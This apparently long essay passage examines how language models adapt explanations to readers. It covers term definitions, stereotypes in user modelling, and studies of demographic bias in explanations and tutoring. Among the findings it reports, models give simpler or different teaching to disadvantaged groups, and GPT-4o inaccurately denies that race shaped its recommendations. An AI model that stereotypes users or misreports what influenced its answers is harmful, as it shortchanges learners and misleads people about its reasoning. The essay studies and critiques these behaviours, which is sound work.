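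Applying the rule to each term separately can produce too many definitions. If an answer contains ten terms and the reader has a 70% chance of knowing each, a model following the rule would explain all ten, although the reader will on average know seven of them. Ten definitions could bury the main point or push out more advanced material, as happened in the experts' explanations. A model with limited space should start with the definitions that reduce the average cost most. In the table, explaining "null hypothesis" reduces it by 1.0 and explaining "statistically significant" reduces it by 0.5, so "null hypothesis" should come first.

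The rule also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of *p*. A model that shares GPT-4's tendency to call known terms unfamiliar would explain too much even with the right threshold. Asking the user could improve the estimate, but answering takes time.

### Explanations that are optional to read

A model could make a definition optional rather than include it for everyone or leave it out. The definition could open when the reader taps the word, or the background could go in a separate note at the end. This is much less of a burden on readers who don't need the explanation, but some who do need it won't read it.

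Let *s* be the small cost to every reader of seeing that a definition is available, and *q* the probability that someone who needs it opens it. Ignoring the effort of opening it, the average cost is

*s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *m*

The table compares the options for *a* = 1, *m* = 4 and *s* = 0.1.

| Chance that the reader knows the term | Define in the text | Leave undefined | Optional, 75% of those who need it open it | Optional, 25% open it |
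|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If three-quarters of the readers who need a definition open it, making it optional is the best choice for terms that the reader has a 55% to 97% chance of knowing. The nurse's chance of knowing "null hypothesis" falls in this range. Below 55%, the model should still put the definition in the text, because too many readers would otherwise miss something they need. If only a quarter open it, an optional definition is never clearly better than both putting it in the text and leaving it out.

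The share of readers who open an explanation probably depends on how easy it is to get. Students in Wittwer and colleagues' experiment could ask for anything, but they had to notice a gap in their understanding, put it into words and type it, and those with false ratings still learned less. Tapping a word takes much less effort. Notes beside every line distracted the Shakespeare experts, so a definition is only optional if it stays hidden until the reader opens it.

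People are also unlikely to open an explanation of something they think they understand. A nurse who has never heard of a null hypothesis may well tap the term, but one who unknowingly misreads p-values has no reason to tap "p-value". Corrections of common misreadings therefore belong in the main text, while optional notes suit terms readers will recognise as unfamiliar.

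## When an inference from background is a stereotype

A model that guesses what someone knows from their profession is judging one person by a group. It does this when it leaves "placebo" undefined for a nurse, and also when it leaves out an equation for a farmer. Most people would probably accept the guess about the nurse and resent the one about the farmer, so the objection to stereotypes must be about more than judging a person by a group.

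### Stereotypes as default guesses

In early research on user profiles, "stereotype" was a neutral technical term. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) described Grundy, a program that recommended novels as a librarian might. Grundy had very little information about new users, so Rich gave it stereotypes, eventually about 90. Each was a list of traits, with a value and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000 for each trait. A trigger, such as a word the user typed, activated a stereotype, and the program added the predicted traits to the user's profile.

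Some of these guesses concerned education, which Grundy recorded on a scale from −5 to 5. The "sports person" stereotype put it at −2 with a confidence of 500, and the "intellectual" stereotype put it at 5 with a confidence of 900. When stereotypes disagreed, Grundy took an average weighted by confidence. If both of these fully applied to a user, the result would be

(−2 × 500 + 5 × 900) ÷ (500 + 900) = 2.5

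Rich intended Grundy to replace its guesses as it got better evidence. Every new user started with the values of an "any person" stereotype, whose confidence ratings were so low that almost anything more specific replaced them. Grundy also stored the reason for each guess, which helped it trace mistakes. In Rich's sample conversation, a user called John Greene described himself as Jewish, among other things, and Grundy recorded an interest in religious questions. When he turned down a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun, Grundy asked about its reasons for suggesting it one at a time, starting with the least certain, until it found that he wasn't interested in the relationship of man to God. It corrected that entry and went on to other books.

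In a test with 23 people, users liked the sound of 72% of the novels Grundy chose with a profile, compared with 47% of those it picked at random. The stereotypes still failed for some individuals. Grundy predicted that ten users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine were. The tenth was not, despite fitting three stereotypes that predicted the interest. Rich also noted that early guesses have more influence than later ones, because they affect what the program asks and observes next.

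Grundy's sentences were too simple to adjust to a user's education. Language models make that adjustment easily, but without Rich's safeguards. A model's guess that a user knows little statistics may not be stored as a separate entry with a confidence rating and a reason, so the user may have nothing to look up and correct.

Avoiding stereotypes would not remove the guesswork, because an answer written for a typical reader still assumes that everyone knows what that reader knows. Designing for one typical user was the usual alternative at the time Rich (1983) argued, in *Users are individuals*, that people often vary too much for this to work.

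### What makes a stereotype wrong

Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, uses "stereotyping" almost as neutrally as Rich did, to mean judging people by a group they belong to or seem to belong to. If a five-year-old loses her mother in a supermarket and runs to someone in a uniform, expecting help from an employee, she is stereotyping but doing nothing wrong. Other philosophers treat stereotyping as a fault by definition. Lawrence Blum, for example, holds that all stereotyping fails to acknowledge people as individuals.

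Philosophers disagree about what treating people as individuals requires. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen says that we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. A model would fail this test if a nurse's profile mentioned a master's degree in epidemiology and the model still wrote for an average nurse. Beeghly objects that the rule applies just as well to a cup in a cupboard. Someone who misjudges a cup by ignoring evidence about it wrongs nobody, so the rule can't explain why the same mistake matters with people.

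Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the explanation on autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives, and says that respecting it doesn't require us to give up generalisations. As Beeghly presents the account, it has two conditions:

- We must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how a person has shaped their own life, where it is relevant.
- We must not judge a person's choices in a way that disparages their ability to choose.

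A user who writes "I left school at 16 and taught myself to program" has given the kind of evidence described in the first condition, and a model that adjusts only to the school-leaving age ignores that evidence. The second condition is harder to break. A model would break it by treating a farmer as someone who could never choose to study statistics, but not by guessing that the farmer probably hasn't studied it.

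Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, reply that we can violate someone's autonomy without ignoring their individuality, for example by locking them up. They propose that we should treat people as agents of the right kind, and point out that people sometimes act as part of a group. On this view, if a nurse asks for an explanation on behalf of her hospital's research committee, a model that fitted the answer to her own knowledge would treat her too much as an individual.

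Lippert-Rasmussen's and Eidelson's accounts also miss some clear wrongs. Beeghly imagines a man on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He can't learn anything about them as individuals from the bus, so he ignores no available evidence, but he still wrongs them. Beeghly concludes in a 2025 book that stereotyping can be wrong in many ways, including prejudice, harm, disrespect and the loss of equality or freedom, and that no single one is present every time. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, finds this compelling but doubts that it can settle disputes, because one side can always deny that a stereotype is disrespectful or say that its benefits outweigh the disrespect.

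Philosophers also disagree about whether a guess can wrong someone if nobody acts on it. Basu (2018) argues in *The wrongs of racist beliefs* that people can wrong others by what they believe about them, even when the evidence supports the belief. One of Basu's examples is a waiter who expects a Black diner to tip badly and could cite a study of tipping to support this. The waiter may have reasoned correctly, but an unjust world can produce evidence for objectionable beliefs. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* defends the opposite view ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). It distinguishes a belief from the attitudes behind it and the actions that follow. On this view, if a party guest assumes that another guest works for the caterer, a racist attitude may wrong that person, and so may treating them as staff, but the belief itself does not.

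This dispute matters for chatbots mainly when they store their guesses. An entry such as "user has limited education" could stay in a chatbot's memory for months without affecting an answer, and a user who found it might still feel wronged. Basu's argument would support the complaint if a stored entry is enough like a belief. On the opposing view, the user could object only to how the chatbot arrived at the entry or to the entry's effects.

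### The arguments over group evidence

Some philosophers think the general suspicion of group evidence is a mistake. Beeghly quotes Richard Arneson, who sees "nothing morally untoward" in responding to people on the basis of statistical indicators, and Frederick Schauer, who doubts that relying on sound but imperfect generalisations is wrong. Ignoring such evidence leads to errors. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) opens with training material for CIA analysts that warns against mistakes about base rates, or how common something is in a group. Physicists are more likely than other users to know the word "variance", and a model that ignored this would often define it needlessly for physicists or leave it undefined for people who need it.

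The case against group evidence is partly about who pays for the errors. Typical members of a group get answers that suit them, while exceptions get bad ones, and the exceptions have to work harder to correct the model. We can calculate how much harder. Let *k* be the share of a group that knows a term, and suppose that people who know it are *L* times as likely to write a certain message as people who don't. After reading that message, the odds that the user knows the term should be

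*L* × *k* ÷ (1 − *k*)

Suppose that 60% of nurses and 20% of farmers know the term "null hypothesis", and that the model stops defining it once the user has an 80% chance of knowing it (odds of 4 to 1). A nurse starts with odds of 1.5, so a message must multiply those odds by an *L* of about 2.7 to reach the threshold. A farmer starts with odds of 0.25 and needs an *L* of 16. A farmer who knows as much statistics as the nurse must therefore give evidence six times as strong, and may have to do so again in every new chat.

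A defender of group evidence could say that this is correct reasoning if the invented percentages were right, but even correct percentages may have unjust causes. If a group knows less because its members had worse schools, simpler answers limit their access to knowledge again. A popular chatbot can also underestimate farmers everywhere, while a librarian who does so affects only the farmers who visit one library.

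These arguments give a model reason to be careful with group evidence, especially when it lowers the estimate of what someone knows. They don't show that the model should ignore such evidence, because a beginner who gets an answer full of undefined terms also loses access to knowledge.

### Four criteria and three hard cases

Four features might separate a fair inference from an objectionable stereotype: whether the inference is accurate, the fact about the user is relevant to the question, the user offered that fact, and the model will revise its guess. Three useful test cases are a model assuming that a nurse knows drug names, that a farmer doesn't know statistics, and that a user's nationality shows how much schooling they have had.

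Accuracy may be a poor test of whether an inference is a stereotype. Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, argues against the idea that stereotypes are false by definition, and it is often unclear what an accurate stereotype would be. "Farmers don't know statistics" could mean that fewer than half of farmers know any, or that farmers know less than other people do. If "statistics" means hypothesis testing, the first claim is probably true, but it is probably true of most other occupations too, so learning that someone is a farmer would give a model no reason to write a simpler answer than it would for a stranger. Only the second claim could justify a simpler answer, and it may be false. Some farmers choose seed using the results of crop trials, which often report whether differences in yield are statistically significant.

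The claim about nurses is accurate in both senses, at least for common drugs. It is less reliable for drugs outside a nurse's field, and a nurse trained in Britain will know "paracetamol" better than the American name "acetaminophen". Average years of schooling differ between countries, but the national average may be a very poor guide to the education of someone who asks a chatbot about p-values. People who ask this are not a random sample of their country, and the question itself suggests some education.

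Relevance depends on how people in the group would have gained the knowledge, or why they would lack it. Nurses study drugs and handle them at work, but farming doesn't stop anyone from learning statistics. A person's job is much better evidence that they know what it requires than that they lack other knowledge. The same fact can be relevant to one part of an answer and not to another. A user's nationality could help a model choose between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", or decide which country's law applies to a lease, but it is a poor reason to leave out an equation.

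Whether the user offered the fact matters because people who describe themselves often want the model to take it into account, but usually for a particular purpose. A user may have mentioned being a farmer to get advice about soil, or their nationality to ask about a visa, without inviting the model to simplify an explanation of p-values months later. A model can also fairly use evidence that the user didn't mean to offer. If a question contains the phrase "reject the null", the user has probably met hypothesis tests before.

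Openness to revision, the main safeguard in Grundy, makes many guesses less harmful, but it can't make a bad guess acceptable. Beeghly discusses Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia that in 1965 refused to serve people who looked gay. Some employees might have been willing to think better of these customers after getting to know them, but that would not have excused refusing to serve them. Openness also helps only if the model gets evidence that its guess was wrong. A nurse who doesn't recognise a drug name will probably ask about it, but a farmer is unlikely to ask for an equation that the model left out.

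Relevance separates the three cases best. The farmer may have offered his occupation freely, and the claim about farmers is true in one sense, but his job is almost no evidence of whether he knows statistics. Only the assumption about the nurse has a good explanation behind it. Even when an inference is fair, whether to explain a term also depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### How often models go beyond the evidence

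In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured over-inference with a test called MirageBench. They created profiles of 150 fictional users, with 15 attributes each, and gave 12 models only three things each user had said. One user, for example, worked as a software engineer in Seattle, had been rock climbing and had a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. For each user, the models then wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend away, chose a birthday gift, described the user's home and guessed what caused the user most stress.

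Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 143,616 claims about the users in these answers and sorted them into four categories. A person who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels agreed with it on 89.8% of them. The last column of the table applies the categories to knowledge and is not from the study.

| Category | Average share | Example from the study | Similar claim about someone who says "I'm a nurse" |
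|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 25.9% | A user who went rock climbing enjoys it | Works in nursing |
| Reasonable | 32.5% | A user watching anime at 4am may be a night owl | Knows common drug names |
| Stereotyped | 10.5% | A software engineer's home has a modern, functional design | Is uncomfortable with equations |
| Fabricated | 31.1% | A climber with a cat wants to meet someone adventurous | Last studied statistics at college |

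Sun and colleagues count stereotyped and fabricated claims as over-inference. The over-inference rate varied more between tasks than between models. It was 27.0% for birthday gifts, which the models could base on a stated hobby, and 57.8% for descriptions of the user's home. Across models, it ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

A claim that went beyond the three facts counted as over-inference even if it matched the rest of the user's profile or the task required it. For example, when a user asked for a weekend itinerary, saying that they were planning a trip counted as over-inference. A convincing letter of recommendation is also almost impossible to write from three casual remarks without inventing achievements.

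None of the tasks tested what the models assumed about a user's knowledge, so these rates don't measure how often explanations rest on stereotypes. An explanation of p-values needs few statements about the reader, which could lower the rate, but its assumptions are often unstated. For example, an answer that doesn't define "null hypothesis" assumes that the reader knows the term, but a judge that looks for claims about the user would find nothing to label.

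The pattern across tasks is more likely to carry over to explanations. Stereotyped claims were most common, at 19.8%, in descriptions of the user's home, for which the three facts gave little relevant information beyond an occupation. Explanations pose a similar problem because they depend on what the reader knows, which a short self-description seldom states. If a model stores invented details in memory, they could also affect later explanations.

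The categories are harder to apply to claims about what a user knows. The study defines a reasonable claim as a natural one-step inference, and a stereotyped claim as one based on associations with a group or occupation instead of evidence about the individual. "This nurse knows common drug names" fits both definitions. A version of MirageBench for explanations would need a further rule, such as checking whether the occupation requires the knowledge.

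Details that don't fit a stereotype seem to reduce stereotyping. The researchers gave a third of the fictional users traits that defied expectations; one was a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds. Of the claims about these users, 7.6% were stereotyped, compared with 12.7% for users who matched common stereotypes. The models saw only the three statements, so the difference must come from their content. A user who says "I'm a nurse and I run clinical trials" may likewise be stereotyped less than one who says "I'm a nurse", though the study did not test single details.

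Models made far fewer mistakes when the researchers asked them only to list what they could infer from the three facts. The judge marked 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences as incorrect. This suggests that models can often distinguish evidence from guesswork when that is the whole task, but don't apply the distinction when they are writing something else.

In a small pilot with two fictional users, the models also updated a memory file over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes per user and removed only 0.4% of its entries per round. An entry describing a user's "urban professional lifestyle" stayed in the file after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The files grew partly because the prompt instructed models to keep entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling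 each stored item as stated by the user, inferred from evidence, or unsupported by evidence. In 1979, Grundy similarly stored a reason with every guess.

### Guesses based on race, gender and names

A user's race doesn't indicate whether they know what a p-value is, so varying it is a clear way to test whether models respond to irrelevant facts. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 invented requests for advice to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each request asked for American universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, and some gave no sign of it. The researchers then used official statistics to find what share of the people in each recommended place were of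 the user's race.

Stating a race had a large effect for every group except white users. Hints about associated activities or organisations had a smaller effect, and dialect had very little. After each recommendation, the researchers asked whether the user's race had influenced it. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended to Black users were on average 35.6% Black when its answer was yes and 15.9% when its answer was no. When the request gave no sign of race, the figure was 12.5%. The difference between 15.9% and 12.5% is fairly small but very unlikely to be due to chance, so some of the "no" answers were wrong. A model's reply to such a question is newly generated text and may not reflect what influenced the earlier answer.

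The results also show why leaving out the user's background doesn't make an answer neutral. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended to white users were 39.3% white when it denied using race, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the user. The default recommendations resembled those for white users, while other users had to say more about themselves to get recommendations that matched their group. A default explanation may likewise suit readers with one kind of education better than others.

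Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the percentages describe how models behaved in 2024. Recommendations also differ from explanations. A Black student may mention race as a way of asking about historically Black universities, but it is hard to think of a similar reason for race to change the difficulty of an explanation of p-values.

Models can also form an internal estimate that conflicts with what a user has told them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied this in three small open models from Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, using 14,000 conversations built from templates. In some, the user first stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, then talked about food, hobbies and other topics stereotypically linked to a different group. To see which group the model's internal state indicated, the researchers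 used linear probes, the simple classifiers that Chen and colleagues used to read a model's estimate of a user's education.

All three models largely retained what users had said about themselves when the later topics were neutral, but conflicting stereotypes sometimes overrode this information, especially for gender. Even in Llama 3.1, the model least affected overall, the probes indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. But when users asked directly about their own gender or race, the answers hardly ever named the stereotyped group. The stereotypes showed more often in responses to indirect requests, such as asking for a story about the user. In Google's Gemma 2, conflicting gender stereotypes raised mentions of the wrong gender by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

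The study did not include education or expertise, so it can't show whether a physicist who talks about farming would start to receive simpler explanations. It does show that asking a model what it has inferred about a user is a poor way to check. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the problem by steering the model's internal state towards the group the user had stated. When the user had stated nothing, steering it towards "no information" worked badly and made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in reply to indirect requests. It may be easier to make a model go by a stated background than to stop it inferring an unstated one.

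Both studies used artificial conversations. The names study by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI is better evidence about everyday use because it drew on real ChatGPT requests. Harmful gender stereotypes were rare, at around 0.1% overall, though they reached about 1% for some kinds of task with older models. MirageBench's figure of 10.5% is much higher partly because it covered only claims about the user, in tasks that called for them, while most ChatGPT requests have little to do with who is asking. OpenAI also counted only harmful stereotypes, after correcting for chance.

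A harmful stereotype rate of 0.1% still means a million such replies in every billion. Counting harmful stereotypes can also miss smaller differences that matter for explanations. Eloundou and colleagues found that replies used friendlier and simpler language slightly more often for users with female-associated names than for users with male-associated names. Many of those replies would look harmless individually, so researchers who audit tutoring answers compare difficulty across whole groups of users.

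## Simpler explanations for disadvantaged groups

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests that later audits have reused. In the picking test, a model receives explanations of one subject at three or five levels of difficulty, in random order, and chooses the one that best suits a student's "experience and prior knowledge". In the writing test, the model writes an explanation, and the researchers average three reading-grade scores, which measure how difficult the language is but not how difficult the concepts are. The prompt includes one fact about the student, such as "low-income", "female" or "physically disabled", but no information about the student's ability.

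The researchers tried 27 such descriptions on three leading models of 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. In the writing test, the explanations from all three followed common stereotypes for income, disability and national origin. For example, GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student as trading apples for a friend's oranges, and to a high-income student in terms of international business and investments. The results for gender were mixed or contradicted the stereotype. In the picking test, Gemini's and Llama's choices contradicted the stereotypes in every category, and GPT-4o chose harder explanations for disabled students than for others.

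The writing test is probably the better guide to how models adjust an explanation's difficulty to the reader. When Weissburg and colleagues described the reader as a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student or an expert, the average reading grade of the explanations was about 7, 10, 13, 17 and 20 respectively. In the picking test, many models chose easier explanations for "expert" students than expected, so choosing an easy explanation doesn't always mean that the model treated the student as less able.

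Their scores show which groups received harder explanations, but not how much harder. Within each category, such as income, they calculated

*Z* = (average for one group − average for all groups) ÷ standard deviation between groups

If a category had two groups, with explanations at grades 10.0 and 10.2, their scores would be −1 and 1. Two groups at grades 10 and 14 would get the same scores.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the picking test on eight models and rated their fairness from 0 to 1. More capable models were not consistently fairer. A small Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.87 and an even smaller one scored 0.20, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.25. A high score doesn't always mean good teaching, because a model that ignored the description of the student would also get one.

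### Income, language and college in two countries

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) reported differences in grade levels and gave the models much fuller profiles. They created profiles of 100 Indian and 100 American students. The Indian profiles covered caste, income, gender, disability, location, type of college, school board and language of schooling. The American ones replaced caste with race and school board with type of school, and left out language. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B) wrote 56,800 explanations of competition mathematics problems and questions from India's national engineering entrance exam, and made 11,200 choices in the picking test.

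Income had a statistically significant effect in all four models. Gupta and colleagues report an effect size of *d* = 0.21 to 0.81, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, an explanation for a high-income student would be more complex than one for a low-income student in 56% to 72% of random pairs. In their detailed results, *d* ranges more widely, from 0.18 to 1.11.

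The table shows differences in the average reading grade of the explanations given to American students for the entrance exam questions. A positive number means that the first group received the more complex explanations. HBCUs are historically Black colleges and universities.

| Comparison | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income − low income | 1.79 | 0.77 | not significant |
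| Ivy League − HBCU | 1.18 | 0.38 | not significant |
| Ivy League − other private college | 1.72 | 0.58 | −0.28 |
| White − Black | 0.60 | 0.32 | −0.28 |
| Not disabled − disabled | 0.22 | 0.33 | −0.40 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that all four models have similar biases, but the results for GPT-OSS don't fit that conclusion well. It wrote more complex explanations for disabled students and for Black students, and income significantly affected its explanations only for Indian students on the mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was closer to the other two models, with an income gap of 0.61 grades and a disability gap of 0.76.

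The college results seem to reflect more complex explanations for Ivy League students rather than simpler ones for HBCU students. Both Qwen and GPT-4o wrote slightly more complex explanations for HBCU students than for students at other private colleges or leading state universities. Caste alone made little consistent difference.

For Indian students, Gupta and colleagues identify language of schooling as the strongest influence on the complexity of explanations. On the mathematics problems, the most complex tenth of the explanations all went to students taught in English, although 37 of the 100 profiles described students taught in Hindi or another regional language. Among students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), India's elite engineering colleges, they report a gap of about 2.6 grades between the two groups. But across all students, the average gap was at most 0.63 grades.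 Qwen had that gap, and its gap for income was larger in the same test. GPT-4o showed no reliable difference by language of schooling. Language of schooling therefore seems to have mattered most in the extreme cases.

The largest gap in the study's main findings is 2.55 grades, between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles. Extremes like these are partly due to chance, because GPT-4o-mini wrote only about 12 explanations for each of the 288 combinations of gender, college, income, caste and disability. Averages over larger groups differ less. High-income students without a disability received explanations at grade 11.33, and low-income students with a disability at 9.87, a gap of 1.46.

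Gupta and colleagues say that disadvantages compound, producing gaps larger than the sum of their separate effects. Their averages don't clearly support this. Low income lowered the grade by 0.68 among students without a disability, and disability lowered it by 0.63 among high-income students. The combined gap exceeds the sum of these effects (1.31) by only 0.15, which is less than the standard error of that difference. For college and income, the combined gap (1.15) is smaller than the sum of the two effects (1.30). Students with several disadvantages did receive the simplest explanations, but mostly because the separate effects added up.

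The result for students at the IITs is more troubling because they had to pass the entrance exam that supplied the questions. GPT-4o-mini still wrote explanations for low-income IIT students 0.92 grades below those for high-income ones. The gap was smaller at the other three types of college, ranging from 0.61 to 0.77. Gupta and colleagues report a similar penalty for low-income rural students in the Ivy League.

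The smaller differences in the study are less certain than their p-values suggest. The researchers treated every explanation as an independent observation, but the 5,000 explanations in a typical test described only 100 students. If the low-income profiles happened to include more students at less prestigious colleges, for example, some of the college effect would look like an effect of income. Such an imbalance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Qwen's 1.79 grades.

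### Differences in tutoring conversations

A single explanation leaves out much of what a tutor does, such as spotting mistakes and suggesting a next step. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as tutors in whole conversations. A small Llama model played a struggling, unmotivated student who kept asking for the answer. The tutor's prompt included one fact about the student, such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class". The model playing the student always received the same instructions, so any consistent difference came from the tutor. Unlike in the two earlier studies, the prompts did not ask the tutor to adapt to the student's background.

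Another model judged each of the tutor's turns on five points:

- whether it recognised the student's mistake
- whether it gave away the answer
- whether it broke the problem into steps, known as scaffolding
- whether it left the student with something to do
- whether it softened its corrections or was blunt

To compare two groups, the researchers paired conversations about the same question, ranked the differences by size, and calculated

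*r* = (*W*₊ − *W*₋) ÷ (*W*₊ + *W*₋)

Here *W*₊ is the sum of the ranks where the first group scored higher, and *W*₋ is the sum where the second did. If *r* is 0.2, the first group has 60% of the rank total and the second has 40%. Zhao and colleagues consider an *r* of at least 0.10 in either direction large enough to matter.

In mathematics, the differences were mainly in teaching steps. The average size of *r* reached 0.144 for scaffolding and 0.169 for leaving the student something to do, but no more than 0.073 for the tone of corrections. Tone varied much more in the other two subjects, averaging 0.129 to 0.294 in physics and 0.102 to 0.168 in chemistry. Across subjects, telling the tutor the student's first language or immigration background generally made more difference than telling it their gender or family income.

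A name alone could change the tutoring. When Zhao and colleagues gave only a name (Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon), the differences averaged about 0.14 in physics and 0.07 in the other two subjects. Llama 3.1 8B had shown the least bias when the prompt described the student directly, but reached 0.205 in physics for pairs of names that differed in both gender and ethnicity. With only four names, the study can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of a particular name.

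All these averages ignore the direction of the difference, so random variation also pushes them above zero. In the detailed results for gender, family income and first language, the 95% confidence interval excludes zero in 43 of 225 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 11, so many of the differences are probably real.

They don't consistently favour the same group, though. When the researchers varied the student's first language in physics, DeepSeek-R1-70B gave one group more scaffolding (*r* = 0.233) but recognised the other group's mistakes much more often (*r* = −0.632). Family income affected the tone of physics corrections in opposite directions for Llama and Qwen. The study is good evidence that tutors treat students differently, but not that they generally teach disadvantaged students less well.

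Training a model to tutor didn't solve the problem either. Compared with the original Qwen, a version trained for teaching showed smaller differences in tone in physics (0.163 against 0.294) but larger differences in recognising mistakes in mathematics (0.165 against 0.102).

### Whether simpler means worse

A simpler explanation does not necessarily teach less, though the usual argument that these differences harm students assumes it does. One pair of explanations in Gupta and colleagues' study shows why. The exam question describes a lamp and a capacitor connected in series to a 200-volt alternating supply. The lamp uses 500 watts and has 100 volts across it, and the student must find the phase angle, which measures how far the current and the supply voltage are out of step.

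Qwen's explanation for a high-income IIT student assumed knowledge of complex numbers and calculus, went straight to the calculation, and had a reading grade of 18.66. Its explanation for a low-income, disabled student from a rural area who attended a state college first explained what a lamp, a capacitor and a phase angle are, and had a reading grade of 8.42.

The explanation for the IIT student wrongly gives the voltage across the capacitor as 200 − 100 = 100 volts. Voltages that are out of phase can't be subtracted like this, and the correct figure is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts. The final answer of 60° is right only because the last steps don't use the wrong figure. A student who learned the method from this explanation could get the next problem wrong. A reading-grade score can't detect this kind of error because it doesn't measure correctness.

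The simpler explanation has a different weakness. Gupta and colleagues limited both explanations to 512 tokens, and the simpler one used so much space on the basics that it didn't reach the answer, while the other did. When the human experts in Wittwer and colleagues' experiment underestimated a student, they similarly replaced advanced statements with basic ones.

The size of a gap matters too. In the Flesch–Kincaid formula, one extra word per sentence raises the grade level by 0.39. GPT-4o-mini's income gap for Indian students on the entrance exam questions was 0.43, or about one word per sentence, which seems very unlikely to affect learning by itself. Qwen's gap of 1.79 equals four to five words per sentence, which readers might notice.

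The picking test is better evidence about content than reading grades are when the choices are mathematics problems with worked solutions, because the levels then reflect how hard the mathematics is. As a teacher, Qwen chose problems averaging level 2.19 out of 5 for high-income American students and 1.38 for low-income ones. A student who kept getting the easier problems would miss practice with harder mathematics, even if the solutions were clear. But GPT-OSS's choices didn't differ significantly by income, and any two models agreed on the level for a given student and subject only slightly more often than chance.

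Students may also learn more from plain prose. Beginners usually learn more with extra support, and a student who learned physics in Hindi may find an English explanation easier to follow if its sentences are shorter. Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English could help such students, and they make no claim about which level is best. If the simpler explanations were better for everyone, the high-income students would be getting the worse ones. Harm from simpler explanations is most plausible for the low-income students at the IITs, since people who already know a subject can learn less from an explanation that goes over the basics.

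The profiles themselves may exaggerate the differences. A typical American profile is "Black from Ivy League from Rural area Public school Male low-income", and few people describe themselves this way when they ask a chatbot for an explanation. The model is also told to suit its explanation to the student's "background and learning level", but it has little except demographic facts to base this on.

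Gupta and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound, because real systems have more ways to personalise an answer. But those systems may also have more evidence of what the student knows, which could reduce the gap. Weissburg and colleagues compare their setup to a first conversation, after which a tutor might correct itself. They add that the tutor's first impression could still delay suitable explanations for some students.

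### Matching difficulty to demonstrated need

Not knowing which explanation is better doesn't justify choosing one by the student's income. Gupta and colleagues say that difficulty should depend on the problem and on what the student has shown they know. Even if the simpler explanations are excellent, choosing by income would give a low-income student who knows the basics an explanation meant for someone who doesn't.

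Someone could reply that income is useful evidence, since richer students have often had better schools. That may be true when a model knows nothing else, but better evidence can make income irrelevant. Let *K* mean that the student knows a concept, *E* the direct evidence, such as an exam result or an attempt at the problem, and *I* the student's income. Income adds nothing if

P(*K* | *E*, *I*) = P(*K* | *E*)

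Admission to an IIT is unlikely to satisfy this equation exactly, because students with the same exam result can still know different things. But it should make income a much weaker clue to what a student knows than among students in general. A model that accounted for this would show a smaller income gap at the IITs than elsewhere, but GPT-4o-mini's gap was largest there.

The principle is harder to apply to a student's first question, which may contain almost no evidence of what they know. Using the same default for every income group would at least avoid the differences found in these studies. Gupta and colleagues suggest offering explanations at several levels of complexity and letting students choose.

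Some facts about a student can justify changing the wording of an explanation without changing its content. If a student mentions that they were taught in Hindi, a model could use shorter sentences and avoid English idioms while keeping every step of the derivation. Language of schooling, unlike income, is a reason to change the wording because it affects how easily someone reads English, but it doesn't indicate whether they can calculate a phase angle.

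### What a study of learning would have to show

None of these studies tested what real students learned. To show that the simpler explanations are worse, researchers would need to change the explanation while keeping the student's knowledge the same. They could do it in four steps:

1. Test how much low-income and high-income students already know about the subject.
2. Have a model write two explanations of each problem, using profiles that differ only in income.
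3. Give each student one version at random, whatever the student's own income.
4. Test all the students on new problems, both immediately and some weeks later.

The charge of harm would be right if low-income students learned less from the explanations written for them than from the other version. If they learned more, the adjustment would help them, and the high-income students' results would show whether it helped everyone. The researchers would also have to check whether income predicted which version worked better for students with the same initial score. If it didn't, there would be no reason for a model given the score to use income as well.

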